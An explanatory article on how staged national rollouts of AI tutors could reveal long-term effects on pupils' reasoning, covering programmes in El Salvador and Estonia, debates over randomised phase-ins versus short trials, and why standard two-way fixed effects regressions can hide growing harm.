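# What staged national rollouts of AI tutors can reveal about long-term effects on learners' reasoning

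## AI tutors, staged rollouts and the effects in question

An AI tutor is a program that uses a language model to help someone learn. A language model is software that picks up patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write replies. The same models run general chatbots such as ordinary ChatGPT, which answer a request as fully as they can. Developers instead set up a tutor to hold the answer back, at least for a while, and to ask questions, give hints and respond to the learner's next attempt.

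Since 2024, several governments have begun to introduce AI tutors across whole school systems, often a few schools at a time. Most experiments on these tutors have lasted weeks or months, but the harms that worry teachers and parents would probably take years to appear. If a country gives tutors to some schools well before others, researchers could compare the two groups of children to learn how years of use affect their reasoning, provided that the groups differ in little else.

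### One homework question, two answers

Suppose a fourteen-year-old has a homework problem about a jacket that costs 60 euros after a 20 percent discount, and asks a general chatbot for the original price. The chatbot replies that the jacket cost 75 euros, because 60 is 80 percent of the old price and 60 divided by 0.8 is 75. The pupil copies this down in a few seconds.

A tutor replies to the same words with a question, perhaps what share of the old price the 60 euros represents. The pupil skips it, adds 20 percent to 60 and answers 72, a very common mistake. The tutor suggests checking this by taking 20 percent off 72, which gives 57.60 rather than 60. After another hint or two the pupil gets to 75, some minutes later and more irritated than with the chatbot. But the tutor has exposed a mistake that neither the pupil nor the teacher would have known about if the pupil had used the chatbot.

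The developers of Estonia's school app call its approach Socratic, according to the e-Governance Academy, which also asks why a student would pick a tool that makes the work harder when another gives the answer at once. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) describes how Google's Guided Learning feature similarly prompts students with step-by-step questions.

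Tutors and chatbots are harder to tell apart in practice. Tutors differ in how soon they reveal the answer, and some national programmes provide an education edition of a general chatbot alongside or instead of a purpose-built tutor. "AI tutors" in a headline about a country's schools may therefore refer to quite different products.

### The national programmes

El Salvador's programme began with ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). By September 2026 it had passed 1,000 schools, and President Nayib Bukele was promising to reach every public school within 18 months, according to Minero's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026). Estonia's AI Leap started with grades 10 and 11 in September 2025 and is expanding across general and vocational education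 in the 2026/27 school year, according to a November 2026 notice from Eurydice, the European network for information on school systems. In Jordan, more than a million students had used an assistant named Siraj by May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), which has an interest in reporting a high number. Kazakhstan has begun with teachers, and OpenAI reported in May 2026 that 84,000 educators had completed AI training. Singapore joined OpenAI's scheme for governments the same month, with support for tools its education ministry is building. England was still choosing suppliers in June 2026, when the UK government picked six companies to develop tutoring tools, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026).

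These figures measure different things. A million students who have "engaged" an assistant may include many who opened it once, and the number of teachers trained doesn't show how many pupils have a tutor. Companies are also reaching schools without any national plan. On 3 November 2026, for example, Google announced that it was adding Guided Learning to every Google Classroom worldwide.

### Early schools and late schools

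A staged rollout brings a programme to some schools earlier than others, in an order set by lottery or by officials. In an imaginary country with forty schools, the ministry gives the tutor to twenty of them in September 2026 and to the other twenty in September 2028. All pupils in a given grade sit an unassisted test, meaning a supervised test without AI, in the spring of 2026, and a new set of pupils in that grade sits the test in the spring of 2028.

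| | Spring 2026 | Spring 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early schools (tutor from September 2026) | 500 | 530 | +30 |
| Late schools (tutor from September 2028) | 500 | 520 | +20 |

The early schools gained 30 points over two years, but the late schools gained 20 points over the same period without the tutor. Perhaps the ministry brought in a new textbook, teachers got used to the test, or a better-prepared year group came through. The early schools' before-and-after gain combines any such changes with the tutor's effect. Subtracting the late schools' gain leaves 10 points, a much better estimate of the tutor's effect than the full 30.

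Schools that get the tutor later serve as the comparison group. Their results are used to estimate how the early schools would have done without the tutor, which nobody can observe directly, so the estimate depends on how comparable the two groups are. If a lottery picked the early schools (a randomised phase-in), the two groups will be alike on average, even in things that nobody thought to measure. Officials who choose the order themselves tend to start where success looks likely, so the early schools might have done better even without the tutor.

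El Salvador's pilot shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of AI tutors from schools' other advantages. In June 2026, 1,198 students from 171 pilot schools sat PISA for Schools, a version of the OECD's international test that lets individual schools compare themselves with whole countries. Their scores were close to the 2022 averages for Germany and Sweden. Officials had chosen the schools for their internet connections, buildings, teacher readiness and willingness to take part, according to *Nayib Bukele* (El Salvador in English, 2026). Schools with those advantages may well have scored above the national average before the tutors arrived, and comparing them with Sweden can't show whether they did. The programme also brought teacher support, new materials and monitoring. Bukele acknowledged that the results do not establish that AI tutors alone caused the scores.

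The Salvadoran result is still useful because it shows that public schools in a poor country reached those scores. But it provides very little evidence about the tutor, and none about whether the pupils could reason better or worse without one.

### How big is 0.1 of a standard deviation?

Because every test has its own scale, researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SDs) rather than raw points. The SD measures how widely scores spread around the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of learners fall within one SD of the average. PISA's designers originally set its scale so that one SD across OECD countries was 100 points. If the imaginary test above works the same way, its 10-point effect is 0.1 SD.

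For a pupil exactly in the middle of the class, a gain of 0.1 SD means moving from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In a class of thirty where nobody else had the tutor, this pupil would overtake roughly one classmate. The same gain is about 10 points in PISA science, which is half a year of schooling by the rule of thumb in the Inter-American Development Bank's *PISA en América Latina y el Caribe 2025* (2026), where 20 points equal one year. A gain can be this small in rank and still equal half a year of schooling because pupils of the same age already differ by several years' worth of learning. The conversion into school years is rough and shouldn't be given much weight.

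Small effects matter more if they accumulate. A loss of 0.1 SD in a single year would be hard to notice in one classroom, but if the same loss were added every year for five years, the middle pupil would end up around 21st out of thirty. Whether losses from AI use accumulate like that is unknown, and an experiment that stops after a term is too short to show it.

Giving pupils a tutor does not make them use it. The effect of the offer (the intention-to-treat effect) is the average difference in outcomes between learners who could use the tutor and those who could not, including learners in the first group who never logged in. If 40 percent of the pupils offered a tutor use it and gain 0.25 SD each, while the rest ignore it and gain nothing, the effect of the offer is 0.1 SD.

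Comparing users with non-users can mislead because pupils decide for themselves whether to log in. Those who do may be keener, or further behind, or have parents who push them to use the tutor, and these differences can affect their results. Where access was not assigned by lottery, evaluators try to get round this problem by matching users with similar students who did not use the tool. *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), from the American non-profit Accelerate, describes studies of this kind that Accelerate funded in 2025–26, covering about 21,000 students in fourteen states. Matching works only to the extent that the two groups are alike in the ways that affect their results.

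The effect of the offer is also what a minister needs to know, since ministers can offer tutors but can't control how pupils use them. But it is an average, and can hide serious harm to pupils who become dependent on the tutor. If a tenth of pupils rely on the tutor so heavily that they lose 0.5 SD, and the other nine tenths gain 0.06 SD, the effect of the offer is about zero.

### Dependence, atrophy and epistemic effects

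People who worry about AI in schools often lump together several harms that should be considered separately, because each would show up differently in the data.

Dependence is reliance on AI for work the learner could otherwise do alone. It shows up as less effort or worse performance when the learner no longer has the tool. For example, after a year with an AI tutor, a fifteen-year-old who writes decent essays might open the tutor before she has finished reading the question. In a supervised exam, she writes half a page and stops. After a couple of weeks of writing without the tutor, she is back to normal, because she still had the skill and had only got out of the habit of starting alone.

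Skill atrophy is the loss of a skill the learner once had. Suppose a boy of eleven passes a test on adding fractions with different denominators. For the next two years, he lets software do that step whenever it comes up inside a longer problem. At thirteen he can no longer do it, and a fortnight's practice doesn't bring it back, so he more or less has to learn it again. Identifying this as atrophy depends on the old test result, which shows that he once had the skill.

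A third possibility, more likely for children, is that they never acquire the skill. Adults start using AI with abilities that can decay, but a ten-year-old is still developing them, and most of what a school teaches in a given year is new to the pupils. A girl who first learns fractions with an AI tutor might do well on her homework but never work out why the denominators have to match, because a hint always gets her past that point. Her test scores would not fall, because she never had the skill to lose. They may even rise every year, only more slowly than they would have without the tutor.

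So a pupil's own record can, in principle, show that a skill has atrophied, but finding out that a pupil never acquired a skill requires a comparison with children who did. A ministry that tracks pupils before and after the tutor arrives, without a comparison group, could see average scores rise while children learned less than they otherwise would have. In the imaginary country above, if the late schools had gained 40 points instead of 20, the early schools' gain of 30 would be 10 points less than the late schools' gain. This is probably the strongest reason to care about the order in which schools get their tutors.

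Something like the girl's situation has already appeared in experiments with older learners. Chen and colleagues found that beginners in a Canadian programming course who had ChatGPT write complete solutions did well on the task but understood little of what they handed in, according to a November 2026 research review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University's SCALE Initiative.

Epistemic effects are changes in how learners form, check and weigh beliefs, including how far they trust what an AI tells them. For example, an AI tutor might give a seventeen-year-old the wrong order for two events in his essay on the causes of the First World War. Two years earlier he would have noticed that his textbook disagreed and looked up the answer, but now he doesn't open the textbook. His essay might still earn a good mark, and his history scores might not change for years, so this is the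 hardest of the harms to detect with ordinary exams.

Ideally, a pupil's trust in an AI tutor would match how reliable it is on the question at hand. A pupil who dismisses everything the tutor produces is as badly off as one who accepts all of it. There are early signs that routines affect trust. In a study of 42 American undergraduates, Islam and colleagues found that students who had to answer before consulting an AI rated it less credible than students with free access did. The ratings alone can't show which group judged the AI more accurately.

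### Short trials, slow effects

Walker and colleagues give the best recent count of the evidence. They look for causal studies, meaning randomized experiments or careful non-randomized comparisons that can attribute a difference in results to the AI tool. Their March 2026 review found 20 such studies. By November the total was 52, of which 42 deal with tools for students. Of the 868 papers added to their collection between the two reviews, 201 used a suitable type of design and 32 met the standard.

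The research has grown, but its coverage is uneven for judging national school programmes. Most of the new studies took place in universities and colleges. Only five of the new student studies come from American schools, up from none before, and the subjects lean towards science and computing. Walker and colleagues say the research does not yet show whether AI tools can produce long-term learning gains.

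The lengths of the studies explain why. Contractor and Reyes gave their follow-up test one week after the lesson. A team from Google and Fab AI had teachers use Guided Learning in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, which is about 2 percent of a twelve-year school career. Chung and colleagues followed 770 Taiwanese high-school students through a five-month Python course, which is long for the field. But every student had the same tutor and only the sequence of practice problems differed, so the experiment can't show the effect of five months with a tutor compared with five months without one.

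Short studies have still given grounds for concern. According to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*, the OECD's 2026 *Digital Education Outlook* concluded that students' gains with AI often disappear, and sometimes reverse, when they lose access. A drop after an hour or a month of use might grow over the years, or it might fade as pupils and teachers learn to use the tools sensibly. Studies that follow the same learners for years could show which happens, but Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* found none that had shown the effects of generative AI on learning. It also reported that OpenAI had released the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a framework for tracking how AI use affects persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving over time. OpenAI says the suite was part of its programmes with governments by May 2026.

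National programmes run for longer than the experiments. El Salvador's pilot schools had used their tutors for just over a year when students sat the June 2026 test. If the government keeps to its timetable, the last public schools will start around March 2028, nearly three years after the pilot schools.

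## Three views on what a national rollout can show

Researchers disagree about how much anyone could learn from a gap like the one between El Salvador's first and last schools. Some, many of them development economists, want ministries to draw lots for the order in which schools get the tutor, then follow the pupils for years. Others doubt that the gap would mean much, since many children in the waiting schools already use chatbots and the tutor keeps changing. People who run experiments on tutors tend to expect to learn more, and sooner, from short trials combined with records of what pupils type.

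Researchers in this debate disagree mainly about how much a national programme could show that smaller studies can't. Almost none of them oppose randomised trials, and some of those discussed below support parts of more than one position.

### Draw lots for the order

The case for randomising a rollout goes roughly like this:

1. A country can rarely give every school a tutor in the same month. It has to buy devices, train teachers and fix internet connections, so some schools will wait whatever the ministry decides.
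2. If some schools must wait anyway, a lottery is a cheap and fair way to choose them, and it makes the early and late groups alike on average.
3. Some effects show up only at this scale, namely effects on whole schools, on small groups of pupils and on later life.
4. So a ministry that stages its rollout without a lottery gives up a chance to measure those effects that it won't get again once every school has the tutor.

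*How to Randomize, Part I*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare course notes from 2009, points out that officials base part of a rollout's order on need or geography and that the rest is largely arbitrary, so a lottery can decide it. A ministry could therefore send tutors to its poorest schools first and draw lots to set the order for the others. Schools that know their turn is coming also have a reason to stay in touch with the researchers. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) is a proposal to follow pupils who use AI-equipped school software from middle school onwards. Its preferred design randomises schools or classes outright, with a staggered rollout as the fallback if operational requirements prevent that.

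The standard precedent is a deworming programme in western Kenya. According to BetterEvaluation's *Primary school deworming in Kenya*, a lottery divided 75 schools into three groups of 25, which began treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001. Hamory, Miguel and colleagues reported in 2021 that pupils with two or three extra years of treatment were earning about 13 percent more per hour up to twenty years later. Epidemiologists have disputed the original study's analysis, so the size of the benefit is debatable. Supporters of randomised rollouts mainly value the programme because researchers could still compare the groups long after every school had begun treatment.

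In "Experimentation at Scale" (2017), Karthik Muralidharan and Paul Niehaus argue that policy experiments in general should be bigger in three ways. Researchers should draw schools or villages from the whole population that a policy will cover, not just from places that are easy to work in. They should test a programme with many participants, so that the results reflect what happens when a government delivers it. And they should randomise large units, such as whole districts, so that the comparison includes effects on neighbours. Muralidharan and Niehaus had already run an experiment like this with Sandip Sukhtankar in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where a lottery set the order in which 157 subdistricts with 19 million people received biometric payment cards. Payment cards are much simpler than tutors, but the example shows that a government can hold a lottery on this scale.

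A trial that gives an AI tutor to half a class can't show what happens when every pupil has one. Teachers might set harder homework or stop setting essays, and pupils might stop asking each other for help. Changes like these could affect pupils' reasoning more than anything in their conversations with the tutor.

Larger samples make it easier to detect effects on small groups of pupils. The previous section imagined a tenth of pupils losing 0.5 SD while the rest gained slightly. In a trial with 644 pupils, that tenth is about 64 children, perhaps 32 with the tutor and 32 without. The averages of groups that small typically differ by about 0.25 SD by chance, so a real loss of 0.5 SD would be easy to miss. With 20,000 pupils, the chance difference falls to about 0.045 SD, or perhaps double that if the lottery assigns whole schools, because pupils at the same school tend to be alike. Researchers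 would still need to identify the vulnerable tenth from something they knew before the tutor arrived, such as low test scores.

The figure of 644 comes from a trial of Medly, an AI tutoring platform, in English schools. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) found an average gain of about two and a half marks out of 35. They couldn't rule out that disadvantaged pupils' gains differed from other pupils' by two marks in one direction or three in the other, so the uncertainty about the gap between the groups was about as large as the average gain.

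The evidence on later life is thinner. Bouguen, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics*, found several trials with large long-run benefits, but researchers had followed up relatively few of the existing trials. One reason is that follow-up is hard to add afterwards. In *Long-run outcomes*, the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research network that specialises in randomised trials of social programmes, warns that finding participants a decade later is expensive and that other programmes may have reached them in the meantime. It advises planning consent, sampling and the lottery with follow-up in mind.

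J-PAL's *AI for social good* also cites Peru as a warning about technology in schools. The country spent about $180 million on laptops for students, and after ten years an evaluation found that students with laptops did no better than those without. J-PAL is now offering to work with governments on evaluations, and its *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit* mentions a dozen randomised projects already under way on AI programmes. In 124 Czech and Slovak schools, Bartos, Cahlikova and colleagues have used a lottery to assign early or delayed access to an AI tool meant to encourage curiosity. Their paper, *Harnessing AI to Spark Curiosity*, warns that the tool could crowd out other learning or affect well-being. They want to know about such trade-offs before anyone releases it widely and permanently.

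### Too late and too fast

The sceptics argue that a long-term comparison needs children who go without AI tutoring for years, and tutoring that stays similar enough over those years for the result to be meaningful. They think that a national rollout in the late 2020s will provide neither. No single text makes this whole argument, and several people who supply its premises still want large trials at some stage. Together, though, the premises are a serious challenge.

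Many pupils already use chatbots. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a 2025 survey by RAND, an American research institute, in which 54 percent of American middle and high school students reported using AI for school. The figure doesn't distinguish pupils who tried it once from those who use it every night. Still, comparing schools that get the official tutor early with those that get it late would mostly show whether its effects differ from those of the AI tools pupils in the late schools had found for themselves. If chatbots were weakening children's reasoning everywhere, both groups would suffer, and the comparison might show no difference.

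Schools that start late also catch up quickly, and some countries have hardly any of them. Laura Kalda, chief operations officer of Estonia's AI Leap, told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme had covered 99 percent of upper secondary schools in its first year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app to boost*. Estonia has 154 such schools, so one or two did not take part. Participation is voluntary, so those schools chose to stay out and wouldn't be a fair comparison.

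Even a slower rollout produces smaller gaps between schools than its total length suggests. If schools joined at an even pace over three years, two schools picked at random would on average have started one year apart. A child who meets an AI tutor at seven might use one for eleven years, and the effect of one year is an uncertain guide to the effect of eleven.

Supporters of randomised phase-ins know about this problem. According to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a phase-in can make long-run effects harder to estimate, and people who expect a programme may change their behaviour before it arrives. For example, a school due to get tutors next autumn might cancel its order for new workbooks. Bartos and colleagues acknowledge that their staggered design can't give clean estimates of long-term effects, because the delayed schools get the tool after the final test.

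The product also changes. Alicea and McCormick (2026) argue in *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, written for the Brookings Institution, that randomised trials assume a stable intervention, while developers of AI tools keep updating models and refining prompts, and users change their habits as they learn what works. They say a state buying AI tools now can't wait years for a study of a version that no longer exists. Something similar happened with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, which British pupils used in a trial in May and June 2025. When LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi (2025) reported the results that December in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, they advised anyone repeating the experiment to use a different model, because Google had moved LearnLM's teaching abilities into its main Gemini models.

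Governments are improvising too. Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation behind AI Leap, told GovInsider in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that "it's like building a plane while it's flying." Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell see the same mismatch across digital technology. In a 2025 report in *Science*, summarised by the University of Cambridge, they describe research on technology's harms as stuck in a "failing cycle" that is too slow for governments to hold companies to account.

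The sceptics conclude that a rollout could, at best, measure the effect of getting the official tutor, as it existed at the time, a year or so early, among children who already had AI. That effect is legitimate to measure, but parents who worry about dependence are asking a much broader question.

### Short trials and good records

Supporters of short trials argue that researchers can look for harm without waiting for a national rollout. If pupils rely on a tutor instead of thinking, their work should get worse when they lose access to the tutor, and researchers can check this within weeks by giving an unassisted test.

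The Medly trial shows how quickly an AI tutor can be tested. Software randomised pupils individually within their schools. Half did a weekly Medly activity of about thirty minutes on a science topic they had already studied, while the others spent the same time revising however they liked without Medly. After four weeks the Medly group scored 0.33 SD higher. The evidence has obvious weaknesses, since Medly paid for the evaluation and 31 percent of the pupils who sat the first test missed the last one, with more dropouts among those without Medly. Harrison and colleagues call the result provisional and propose to keep repeating such trials with new pupils, schools and versions of the software. At one trial a term, a country with three school terms a year would have nine results in three years, each for the version of the tutor that pupils were using at the time.

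This is also their answer to changing products. The model behind a tutor may change every few months, but functions such as feedback on mistakes change more slowly, and the aim of getting pupils to reason through problems hardly changes. If researchers record which version they tested, a run of small trials can show how much the effect varies and perhaps why. Alicea and McCormick favour a similar order, with quick comparisons of design choices first and large randomised trials once a tool is stable.

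Usage records can help explain the test results. Walker and colleagues describe an analysis of an American adaptive mathematics platform by Rismanchian and colleagues. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on text problems than on problems with graphs, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. In supervised tests, they did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. Together, these findings suggest that students had been skipping the practice they needed, though neither would be very convincing alone. The researchers found this without a lottery or a ministry, by combining usage records with supervised tests.

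In the LearnLM trial, human tutors checked every message before a pupil saw it, and the researchers kept all 3,617 of the model's drafts. Of the drafts the tutors changed, 44 percent needed a different pace, often because the model kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience, which exam marks would not have shown. The trial had only 165 pupils. In *Launched*, which announces a second trial, Eedi says it kept the first one small to concentrate on rigour.

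The most ambitious version of this approach comes from OpenAI, which sells the technology. Its *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised study of ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through problems. The study included more than 300 college students. Those with access scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics, while in neuroscience the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI concluded that test scores after short use don't show how a learner changes over time, and it built the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which automatically grades conversations and follows the same learner for months. In one of the largest trials of this method, OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford to test the suite on nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 within a national rollout.

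J-PAL objects to relying on such records alone, warning in its *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) that data on engagement and technical performance can't show whether a programme improves learning in the real world. Harrison and colleagues agree. In their trial, each extra question a pupil answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks. But because pupils chose how much to do, they draw causal conclusions only from the lottery and use the records to suggest what to test next.

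It is harder for short trials to show whether learning lasts. The best test of this in the LearnLM trial was whether pupils correctly answered the first question of the next topic. Of those who had the AI's help on the previous topic, 66 percent did, compared with 61 percent of those who had a human tutor alone, and the plausible range for the difference included zero. Supporters of short trials would reply that they can extend the follow-up, and that a design that harms pupils' learning within a month is worth fixing now. They argue that repeated trials could have eliminated the worst designs by the time the first children with three years of AI tutoring sit an exam.

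### The questions on which they part

Each of these disagreements turns on something that researchers could find out:

1. Do pupils in schools without the official tutor use AI much less than pupils in schools that have it, or in different ways? If their use is nearly the same, a lottery among schools can't reveal much about AI in general.
2. How long do early and late schools differ in what their pupils do with AI, and can researchers still detect an effect on reasoning after the late schools catch up?
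3. Does the effect of a few weeks with a tutor predict the effect of several years? Most of the case for short trials depends on this, since losses that take years to build up would escape them.
4. Can records of pupils' conversations predict how the same pupils will do in an unassisted test, or whether they will notice when the tutor is wrong?
5. When a developer replaces the model behind a tutor, how much does the tutor's effect on learning change?
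6. Does a tutor have the same effect when a whole school uses it as when half a class does, and how much of a school's improvement comes from the training, devices and materials that arrive with the tutor?
7. Will governments let a lottery set the order, stick to it when late schools complain, and give independent researchers the results?

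## How the order of adoption becomes a causal estimate

Answering most of those questions requires estimating a tutor's effect from the order in which schools get it. With forty schools and two start dates, one subtraction was enough. Real rollouts have more start dates and more years of results, and the method that economists and medical researchers long used in such cases can miss a harm that grows over time.

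### One group of schools, one year

Suppose a country has two equal groups of schools and tests a new set of pupils in the same grade every year. Group one gets the tutor at the start of year two, and group two at the start of year three. Every school's average would stay at 500 without the tutor, but using it lowers the average to 498 in a school's first year of use and 494 in its second.

| | Year one | Year two | Year three |
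|---|---|---|---|
| Group one (tutor from year two) | 500 | 498 | 494 |
| Group two (tutor from year three) | 500 | 500 | 498 |

For schools that started using the tutor in year g, the effect in year t is their average score that year minus the average they would have had without the tutor. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call this the group-time average treatment effect. For group one it is 498 minus 500 in year two, or -2, and 494 minus 500 in year three, or -6. For group two it is -2 in year three. A real ministry would see the 498s and the 494 but would have to estimate the 500s from other schools.

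If a lottery set the order, the effect is easy to estimate in year two. Group two has not started, and the lottery chose its schools, so its average of 500 is a fair estimate of what group one would have scored without the tutor. The estimated effect is 498 minus 500, or -2, which is correct.

Even with a lottery, the comparison must assume that the tutor has no effect on a school's results before it arrives, which economists call no anticipation. A waiting school that cancels its workbook order early breaks this assumption. If enough schools in group two did that to pull the group's average down to 499 in year two, the estimate would shrink from -2 to -1, although the tutor had done just as much harm. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2021) points out that researchers can count a school as having started when it could first react to the news. That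 helps if each school hears a year before its tutor arrives, but if the ministry publishes the whole order on the first day, every school can start reacting at once and no unaffected group is left for comparison.

A lottery can also produce groups that differ by chance. Suppose group one scored 504 in year one, before it had the tutor, while group two scored 500, and both scored 500 in year two. Comparing only the year-two scores gives an effect of zero, while subtracting group one's whole 4-point head start gives -4. Roth and Sant'Anna show that both methods are right on average over many lotteries, but that the most precise estimate usually subtracts only a share of the head start, which depends on how well a school's past scores predict its later ones. If about half of a chance advantage normally carries over to the next year, group one would have scored about 502 without the tutor, so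 the estimated effect is about -2.

This adjustment can make estimates much more precise. Roth and Sant'Anna applied it to data from a training programme that reached Chicago police officers in random order. The original study had reported large falls in complaints and in the use of force, but a statistical error had inflated them. A corrected analysis with an earlier method could rule out only reductions in complaints of more than 33 percent. With the adjustment, Roth and Sant'Anna could rule out reductions of more than 13 percent using the same data.

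### When officials choose the order

When officials start with the best-prepared schools, as in El Salvador's pilot, comparing average scores would flatter the tutor. The usual answer is to compare changes, as in the forty-school example:

effect = (early schools' score in year t − their score in the year before they started) − (waiting schools' score in year t − their score in that same earlier year)

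Economists call this difference-in-differences. It relies on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the tutor, both groups' average scores would have changed by the same amount. Early schools may start 40 points ahead, as long as they would have stayed 40 points ahead. Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate the score the early schools would have had in year t without the tutor. They start with those schools' last score before the tutor and add the waiting schools' change for each year through t. The assumption must hold for each added year.

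Keen schools going first is therefore a bigger problem for long studies than for short ones. Suppose the early schools were already improving by 3 points a year because they had ambitious heads and new broadband, while scores at the late schools were flat. A tutor with no effect would appear to raise scores by 3 points after one year and 15 after five, which would look just like a benefit that builds up with use. On the scale from the forty-school example, 15 points is 0.15 SD, or very roughly three quarters of a year of schooling. If the tutor actually lowered scores by 2 points a year, it would appear to raise them by 1 point a year.

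A ministry that does the opposite, sending tutors first to schools whose results have just collapsed, can also misjudge their effect. Some of those schools merely had a bad year and would have recovered anyway, so the ministry wrongly attributes their recovery to the tutor. Labour economists call this pattern Ashenfelter's dip. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) has to rule it out by assumption for its results to hold.

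Researchers can look for such problems in the years before the rollout. If scores in early and late schools moved together from 2021 to 2025, for example, it is more plausible that they would have continued to do so without the tutor. If the early schools were already pulling ahead, the assumption is doubtful. Callaway and Sant'Anna note that nobody can test parallel trends after the rollout, because nobody sees the scores the early schools would have had without the tutor. The earlier years can provide evidence against the assumption but cannot confirm it. In their own study of how American minimum wages affect teenage employment, tests rejected parallel trends in the simple comparison and raised doubts about the version that compared places with similar characteristics, so they advise readers to take the findings with care.

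Early and late schools can pass the test even if their scores are slowly drifting apart. A drift of 1 point a year is hard to see in four years of noisy school averages, but it adds up to 5 points over five years, nearly as much as the second-year harm in the example. For a programme that began between 2024 and 2026, the years before also include the pandemic, when closures hit some schools much harder than others. Early and late schools may have diverged or converged in those years for reasons that do little to predict how their scores would have changed afterwards without the tutor.

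Callaway and Sant'Anna's method can also give more weight to waiting schools that resemble the early ones in characteristics such as size, location and past results. This only works if such schools exist. If every school with fast internet started in the first wave, no waiting school will match them on internet speed.

Test scores raise a subtler problem. Suppose that early schools average 80 percent on a test and late schools 40 percent, and that a better textbook raises every school's score by a tenth. The early schools go up to 88 and the late ones to 44. The trends are parallel in proportional terms, but the early schools gained 4 more points, which an analyst working in points would attribute to the tutor. Roth and Sant'Anna warn that parallel trends usually depends on the choice of scale unless the timing was random. Because the scale of a school test is partly arbitrary, it would be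 worth checking whether the estimate holds on a different scale.

Rollouts ordered by officials can still sometimes support causal estimates. Roth and Sant'Anna cite Deshpande and Li's study of American social security offices, which found that some characteristics predicted whether an office would close, but none consistently predicted when. Similarly, officials might have good reasons for choosing which 300 schools get AI tutors, but connect them in whatever order the broadband contractor finds convenient. Comparing those schools with each other would be much more credible than comparing them with schools that officials passed over, and researchers could check whether the earlier and later schools looked similar before the rollout.

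Even a sound estimate applies mainly to the schools that started using the tutor. Callaway and Sant'Anna allow for selective timing, where those with the most to gain from a policy adopt it first. If the most enthusiastic schools also use the tutor best, the effect in early schools will be better than the effect to expect when the tutor reaches the rest of the country. A lottery also removes this problem, at least among the schools in the draw.

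### How the usual regression turns -2 into 0

Researchers can do the subtraction by hand when there are two start dates, but with ten they have traditionally used a regression, which finds the numbers that make a formula fit the data as closely as possible. The formula has a constant for each school, to absorb lasting differences between schools, and a constant for each year, to absorb changes that affect every school. It adds one more number whenever a school has the tutor, and that number is the estimated effect. Economists call this a two-way fixed effects regression. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found that 20 percent of the empirical articles in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2012 used one, although fewer than a tenth of those dealt with staggered start dates.

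The formula has only one number for the tutor, so it treats the effect as the same in a school's first year of use as in its fifth. The regression works well if that is true, but its result can be badly wrong if it isn't, as the table of 500s and 498s shows.

Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved that the regression's estimate is a weighted average of all the comparisons between two groups that the data allow. In the example there are two:

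1. Early schools against schools that haven't started. From year one to year two, group one drops by 2 points and group two stays flat. The estimate is -2, which is right.
2. Late schools against early schools. From year two to year three, group two drops by 2 points as it starts using the tutor. Group one, which the calculation uses as the comparison, drops by 4, from 498 to 494. The estimate is -2 minus -4, which is +2.

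The groups are equal in size, so the standard regression gives the two comparisons equal weight and estimates an effect of 0, even though the tutor has harmed every school in the country in every year of use.

The second comparison goes wrong because the tutor is still lowering group one's scores, and the calculation treats that fall as something that would have happened at every school anyway. Schools whose scores are falling slowly appear to improve when the comparison group's scores are falling quickly. If the loss had stayed at 2 points in both years, group one's scores would have been flat from year two to year three, and both comparisons and the regression would have given -2.

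De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille describe the same flaw in terms of weights. With two groups and three years, the regression's estimate is half of group two's effect in year three, plus all of group one's effect in year two, minus half of group one's effect in year three. For the tutor, this is -1 - 2 + 3 = 0. Because the effect in the second year of use is subtracted, greater long-term harm makes the tutor look better. If the second-year loss were 10 points instead of 6, the regression would show the tutor raising scores by 2 points.

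The regression can also overestimate the tutor's effect. Suppose pupils enjoy the tutor's novelty and score 6 points higher in the first year than they would have without it, but only 2 points higher in the second. The regression would then estimate a gain of 8 points, more than the tutor produced in either year.

Adding years to the study doesn't help. *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (Halkiewicz and Alexeev, 2026) covers rollouts where equal groups start one after another until everyone has joined, and where the effect grows in a straight line. It shows that the regression then estimates the effect half a period after a group starts, however long the study runs. The tutor example fits this exactly, since a line through -2 after one year and -6 after two crosses 0 at half a year. With annual tests, a ten-year national rollout analysed in this way would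 estimate the tutor's effect after six months. The paper also shows that every length of use beyond about half the study gets a negative weight, although a long study is run to measure the effects of long use.

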